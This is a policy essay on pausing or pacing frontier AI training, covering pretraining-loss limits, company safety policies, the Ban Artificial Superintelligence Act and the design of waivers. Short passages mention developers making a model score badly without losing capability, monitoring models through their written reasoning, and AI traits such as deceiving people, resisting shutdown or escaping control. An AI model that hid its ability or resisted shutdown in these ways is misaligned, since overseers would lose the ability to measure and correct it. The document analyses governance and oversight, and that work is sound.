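Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text after the first stage of its training. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely options, so a loss of 0.7, in natural logarithms, means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two. Better training methods lower the loss without more compute, so a limit on loss would still apply to a developer who reached it with half the usual compute.

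Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. The proposal asks developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One suggested milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out. Development would proceed in steps instead of stopping for a fixed time.

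Kaplan welcomed the publication, released Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks a limit based on loss would have drawbacks that other measures would have to offset. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit would push companies to rely more on that stage, which Lorica notes has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

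OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have permitted almost everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

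Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this gap from 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. On these figures, a strict limit on loss would leave progress at about 52% of its current rate (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading companies' models. It may also overstate how much the limit would slow progress, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

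Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into pieces. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more pieces than OpenAI does, so its models would look closer to any limit on loss per piece. Using a measure that does not depend on the division, as Ivanov's study did, can fix this. Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain that a developer could make a model score badly without making it less capable. They want outside auditors to inspect the data and algorithms and to test for hidden ability. They still expect some cases in which nobody can say whether a design choice is manipulation, and Pachocki's proposal does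 not specify who would decide them.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about methods that companies discover but can't yet use. If efficiency triples every year during a three-year limit, a developer who can train again afterwards will get 27 times as much from the same compute. Someone could also steal or leak the methods during the pause. A compute limit has the same problem, which is another reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research. Larsen and colleagues still favour the loss limit, because even a temporary slowdown gives people more time and companies could amend a first standard later. They would favour it much more if it also restricted progress in pretraining methods.

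A member of the AI evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks loss is a much better measure than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration has come from efficiency. A treaty could use both. Inspectors can estimate compute before a run begins, then use loss during the run to check whether the developer is getting more from that compute than expected. Neither measures how much a model gains from reinforcement learning per unit of compute, so the authority would still need capability tests.

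### Conditions that companies write for themselves

OpenAI's limits would be voluntary, as are most of the conditions under which AI companies promise to hold back a model, so the companies that set them can also change them. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR examined twelve companies' safety policies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

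In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that models able to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks "could pose serious risks", but that the exact threshold and the safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyberattack category without specifying either. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic still tests for the ability but has not committed in its policy to apply safeguards if the result is bad. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 both contained cyber thresholds.

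This shows that Anthropic removed a possible constraint while models were getting better at the skill concerned, but not that it did so because a model was about to meet the condition. Anthropic had never finished defining the condition, so there was no set threshold for a model to approach. This is a weakness of conditions that companies postpone defining, since outsiders cannot tell when one has been met.

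The companies explain why their safeguards depend on one another. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind writes that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI assesses "marginal risk", which depends partly on what other developers do. The concern has some basis, since Scher and colleagues, even though they want a complete halt, estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But if each company adjusts its safeguards to match its rivals', the least careful one can loosen the standard for all of them. Anterola and colleagues warn of this race to the bottom, and add that because the tests are private, outsiders often cannot check whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

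A company can revise a commitment without weakening it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that Anthropic has completed or "meaningfully modified". Anthropic finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, almost three months early, and so removed it from the roadmap in October 2026. The archive preserves the original wording and target date, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it did.

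Companies can also hold back voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed its newest model to develop more protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause applied to general release (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026), so it did not prevent the risks that arise once a model exists, which concern Barnett most. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of development itself by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

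The delay is evidence against the view that competition makes all voluntary restraint impossible. But Anthropic chose the delay's length, judges its success and can end it alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and uses the announcement to urge the federal government to adopt training pauses.

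## Exceptions and enforcement during a pause: waivers, exempt uses and budgets

Any government that adopted a training pause would soon receive requests for exceptions, many with reasonable arguments. How much the pause restrained training would depend on which requests the government granted and whether anyone could check what the applicants then did.

### Four exceptions and the arguments for them

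Armed forces would probably be among the first to ask for an exemption. A country may have rivals that have not joined the pause or that cheat, and it might want a stronger model to find weaknesses in its own networks before an enemy does. But a military model that leaks or escapes control is as dangerous as a civilian one. Barnett warns that states may keep inspectors from counting the chips in sensitive military data centres and stockpile chips before a prohibition begins. If one government exempted its military, others would have a reason to do the same, because none could see how much the rest were training.

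Whether medical models need an exception depends on where the compute limit is set. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is just over a limit of 10^24 but far below one of 10^25. Barnett would allow training aimed at narrow, safe domains, but biology is not clearly safe. A model that helps design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen, which is why President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Doctors also use general language models, so a company could describe almost any large training run as medical.

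Much safety research can be done on existing models, which Barnett's version of a pause lets people keep running. Researchers would need an exception mainly to train larger models. They can argue for one on the grounds that a pause is supposed to give them time to work and that some failures may appear only in more capable models. But the experiment would create the kind of model that the pause was supposed to prevent.

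Companies with a model already in training would ask for an exception, arguing that they started lawfully and stand to lose their investment. But these could be the most capable models, and if companies expected an exception, they would hurry to start new runs before the deadline. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 applied its strictest federal standards to new plants, which gave owners a reason to keep old ones open for decades. Companies would also lose less of their investment by stopping a run than it seems, because developers regularly save the weights during training and could resume from the last copy if the pause ended.

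### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only "match" human performance or could easily be modified to do so.

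The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the text lists six such traits, any one of which is enough for a system to be banned. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions.

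The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors' summary doesn't give a budget or funding source for the department.

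Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and according to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term Sanders and Casar do not define in their summary.

The summary lists no exception for defence, medicine, safety research or models already in training. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of "medical breakthroughs". A model like ESM3 would remain lawful if it had none of the listed traits, but safety researchers could not possess a deceptive model to study it. The ban on possession would also cover existing models with a listed trait, although the department could hardly supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities unless someone kept those models for a time. Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme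 Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Unless the bill provides otherwise, a rule about what a "person" may do might not bind the Pentagon, though it would bind its contractors.

Companies normally benefit when a regulator lacks staff, but under this condition for ending the pause, an understaffed department would prolong it. Companies would therefore want Congress to fund the department quickly, and they would also want its first rules to be weak. A president who wanted to end the pause could appoint a small staff, call it complete and approve lenient rules. The charters would then work as waivers, and the department would largely determine how strict they were.

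Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors themselves said in September that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason's reading of the text is persuasive, but the objection may not trouble sponsors who think today's AI is already too dangerous. Banning widely used products would create strong demand for exceptions, and the sponsors have not said who should get them.

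ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Others told Casar that a mandatory American pause should wait for an international agreement. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI, and this bill might attract some Republicans.

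### Exemptions by email

Waivers can spread quickly once an official decides to grant them. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from a limit on toxic air pollution for up to two years if the technology to meet the limit is not available and the exemption is in the interests of national security. The president can renew an exemption any number of times but must report each one to Congress.

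No president had used this power before 2025. On 24 March that year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened an email address for requests for exemptions from nine sets of standards and gave companies until the end of the month to write in. Fifteen days after the address opened, President Trump exempted coal-fired power plants belonging to 47 companies from limits that the EPA had tightened in 2024. The Associated Press counted at least 66 exempted plants. In July he exempted dozens of chemical and medical sterilisation plants, along with iron ore processors. In the autumn he exempted copper smelting and coke production, and the total passed 150 plants.

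The two conditions did little to restrain the president. In 2024 the EPA had found that most of the coal fleet already met the main new limit, on soot-like particles that carry toxic metals. The president still declared that the necessary technology did not exist in a commercially viable form. That is a looser test than whether the technology is available, and using it was a form of conversion that needed no new legislation.

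Environmental groups sued over the coal exemptions in June 2025 and over others later in the year. They faced a legal obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the statute people normally use to challenge federal decisions. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court declined to review a decision that Congress had left to the president's discretion. The EPA repealed the 2024 limits for coal plants in February 2026. The limits would not have applied until July 2027, so the exemptions had not yet allowed any coal plant to pollute more than it otherwise could have, but for ten months they had given owners a reason not to buy the equipment needed to meet the limits.

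### Who obtains exceptions

Applicants with political connections may do better than others with an equally good case. Some of the best evidence comes from the tariffs that the first Trump administration began placing on Chinese goods in 2018. American companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exclude a product, for example because they could not buy it outside China or the tariff would cause severe harm. The audit agency GAO counted about 53,000 requests, of which officials denied 87%.

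*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, 2025) examines 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions from publicly traded companies, of which officials approved 1,022, or 14.6%. In regressions that held other characteristics constant, companies whose earlier contributions to Republicans were one standard deviation higher were 3.94 percentage points more likely to win approval. The same increase in contributions to Democrats went with a chance of approval 3.40 points lower. Starting from the average approval rate, that would mean a chance of 18.5% for the Republican donor and 11.2% for the Democratic one.

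These are correlations, and companies that donate may also hire better lawyers or choose stronger cases. Political favour is the more likely explanation, though, because better lawyers would not explain why giving to Democrats reduced a company's chances. The study covers one programme under one administration and leaves out private companies. Even among well-connected applicants, most failed. The incentive to seek favours could be stronger during an AI pause. A tariff exclusion covered a product and so helped every company that imported it, while a training waiver would let one developer build a model that its competitors could not lawfully build.

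### The case for waivers

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) defends laws that let an agency set aside even their central requirements. It distinguishes this power from the more familiar small waiver, which relieves an applicant with an unusual hardship. Barron and Rakoff argue that Congress often cannot agree to revise an old law, and that a broad waiver power lets the law adapt while the original text remains the default. The power can also help a law pass, because legislators can accept a strict rule if they know the agency can relax it later. Congress chooses whether to grant the power and can attach conditions, and courts can require the agency to give reasons.

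One example is the No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001. It required schools to make every pupil proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014, which was impossible. Congress was due to revise the law in 2007 but did not. From 2011 the Education Department offered waivers to states that adopted reforms it favoured, and more than 40 states obtained one. In 2015 Congress replaced the law and restricted the department's power to attach such conditions to waivers.

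A training pause could need the same flexibility. If the limit turned out to be far too strict, governments that could not waive it might abandon the whole agreement. The Endangered Species Act shows how allowing rare exemptions can relieve this pressure. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, and Congress responded by creating a committee that could exempt projects from the Act. Congress soon exempted the dam directly but kept the Act. The committee granted only two exemptions in its first forty years.

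The cases do not show that broad waivers help a rule survive. The education law and the coal limits both gave way after officials had issued waivers on a large scale, although both already had powerful opponents. A better test would compare restrictions with no waiver power, a narrow one and a broad one, matched as closely as possible for the strength of initial opposition. If repeal is the greater danger, rules without waivers should be repealed sooner, especially after officials refuse urgent requests. If leakage is the greater danger, the share of activity under broad waiver powers should grow without new evidence of safety, and opponents should keep pressing for repeal. During a pause, the authority could watch for both dangers by recording how much compute it allowed under waivers and whether refused applicants left the country or campaigned to end the agreement.

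### Safeguards and what they cost

Automatic expiry is among the simplest safeguards, but the whaling and methyl bromide cases suggest it works best when someone else must approve the renewal. The air-pollution exemptions lack that check, because the president who granted them can also renew them. Expiry also makes planning harder for honest applicants and creates repeated work for officials. In AI, a model trained under a waiver would still exist after the waiver ended, so the expiry date would have to apply to running the model as well as training it, and the authority would need custody of the weights.

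Publishing each decision, its reasons and the total amount waived lets outsiders look for favouritism. Fotak and colleagues could study the tariff exclusions because the government had published the requests and decisions. Publication did not prevent the pattern they found, and whaling totals were public throughout. Because the reasons may reveal trade secrets or military plans, an authority could publish only the compute, the general purpose and the vote in every case, and show the full reasons to inspectors from the other governments.

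A yearly cap limits the damage even if officials approve weak applications. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state keep a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for medical, research and protective purposes combined, so calling the work defensive does not raise the limit. The Montreal Protocol also caps emergency uses of methyl bromide. But a cap can force officials to refuse a good application late in the year, and applicants can treat it as a target and ask for whatever remains. The cap should also be calculated from a fixed base, unlike the American cap on chip exports to China, which rises with domestic sales.

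Collective approval takes the decision away from the party that benefits. This worked reasonably well for methyl bromide, though the availability of substitutes also helped. Under the Endangered Species Act, five of the committee's seven members must agree to an exemption, but the committee has to grant one if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. The same clause in an AI pause would also let a single official bypass the vote. Changes to definitions can require collective approval too. Under an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, the energy secretary would need Congress's approval to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations with a new definition, according to Congress Docket. Collective approval is slow, and members may trade votes. With only two governments on the council, either could hold up a harmless medical project to gain something unrelated.

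Fees can fund enforcement without general taxes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. But a regulator that earns money only when it grants a waiver has a reason to grant more, and the US government's share of chip sales to China created a similar conflict. A charge on every monitored data centre, or on each application whatever the result, would avoid this conflict. Large fees could still exclude universities, and an agency whose budget depends on an industry may hesitate to shrink that industry.

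A right to sue lets people outside the authority enforce its conditions. Australia's case against Japan ended a whaling programme that scientific reviewers could only criticise. In the United States, though, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress cannot remove this requirement by creating a right to sue. A company that lost business to a rival with a waiver could probably show such an injury, but a citizen who feared a catastrophe probably could not. Lawmakers could improve the chances of court review by giving the waiver power to an agency instead of the president. Lawsuits would also delay urgent projects, and companies would sue when they were refused waivers.

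### A capped waiver pool

Suppose a pause forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, but members set aside 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year for waivers. No waived run may exceed 2 × 10^24, and each counts in full against the pool. Four applicants come forward in the first year:

| Applicant | Request (10^24 FLOP) | Decision | Granted (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory designing vaccine proteins | 1.5 | Approved, with tests for misuse | 1.5 |
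| Safety group studying deception | 2.0 | Approved for a smaller model, which reviewers think is enough | 1.2 |
| Defence ministry looking for software flaws | 3.0 | Cut to the maximum for one run | 2.0 |
| Company with a half-trained general model | 4.0 | Refused, but inspectors store the saved weights | 0 |
| Total | 10.5 | | 4.7 |

The remaining 0.3 × 10^24 lapses at the end of the year. If the authority had approved every request, the largest run would have been four times the normal limit. Instead, it is twice the limit. A run of that size would occupy about 1,950 H100 chips for 30 days at 40% of full speed.

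The maximum for one run gives most of the protection, because ten small models are usually less capable than one large model trained with the same total compute. The pool is meant to keep exceptions rare. It also gives applicants a reason to challenge one another, since compute that goes to a weak project is no longer available for theirs. With unlimited waivers, the risk from each approval falls on the public, and few people have a strong reason to object. Applicants could still inflate their requests or agree not to criticise each other, so independent reviewers would have to check how much compute each project needed.

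Both caps would have to fall with the main limit. If efficiency tripled in a year and the authority cut the limit to 3.3 × 10^23, the pool should fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 and the maximum run to 6.7 × 10^23. If the authority left the maximum unchanged, a waived run could be six times the normal limit instead of twice. Members would also have to add together successive waivers for the same model. Otherwise, a developer could train it a little further each year.

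### Why steady funding is not enough

Reliable funding does not protect an agency from a director who wants it to do less. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had unusually secure funding by American standards, because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve and does not need a yearly vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 a new acting director told staff to stop most of their work and declined the next transfer of funds. The bureau then tried to dismiss most of its employees, and in July Congress cut the amount it could draw. Freeman and Jacobs would call the director's actions structural deregulation.

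Hiring would be difficult even under a supportive director. Most US federal salaries stop at about $200,000, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Someone hoping to return to industry after two years at the authority may not want to anger a future employer. Higher pay and a ban on moving straight to a regulated company would help, but the ban would also discourage some good applicants. Inspectors would need security clearances for military sites, which might take months to get. Training inspectors before a pause begins would therefore be safer than relying on recruiting them afterwards.

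Skilled inspectors also need a legal right to enter buildings and a government willing to let them in. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and a larger budget would not have kept them there. Barnett expects a similar problem with military data centres and secret research programmes, where even an honest government may be unable to prove that it is complying. If governments do not trust the equipment that monitors a rival's chips, they could demand to see everything that runs on those chips. As a last resort, a government could disconnect its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would give much stronger assurance about those chips, but nobody could use them to run existing models, including medical and defensive ones.
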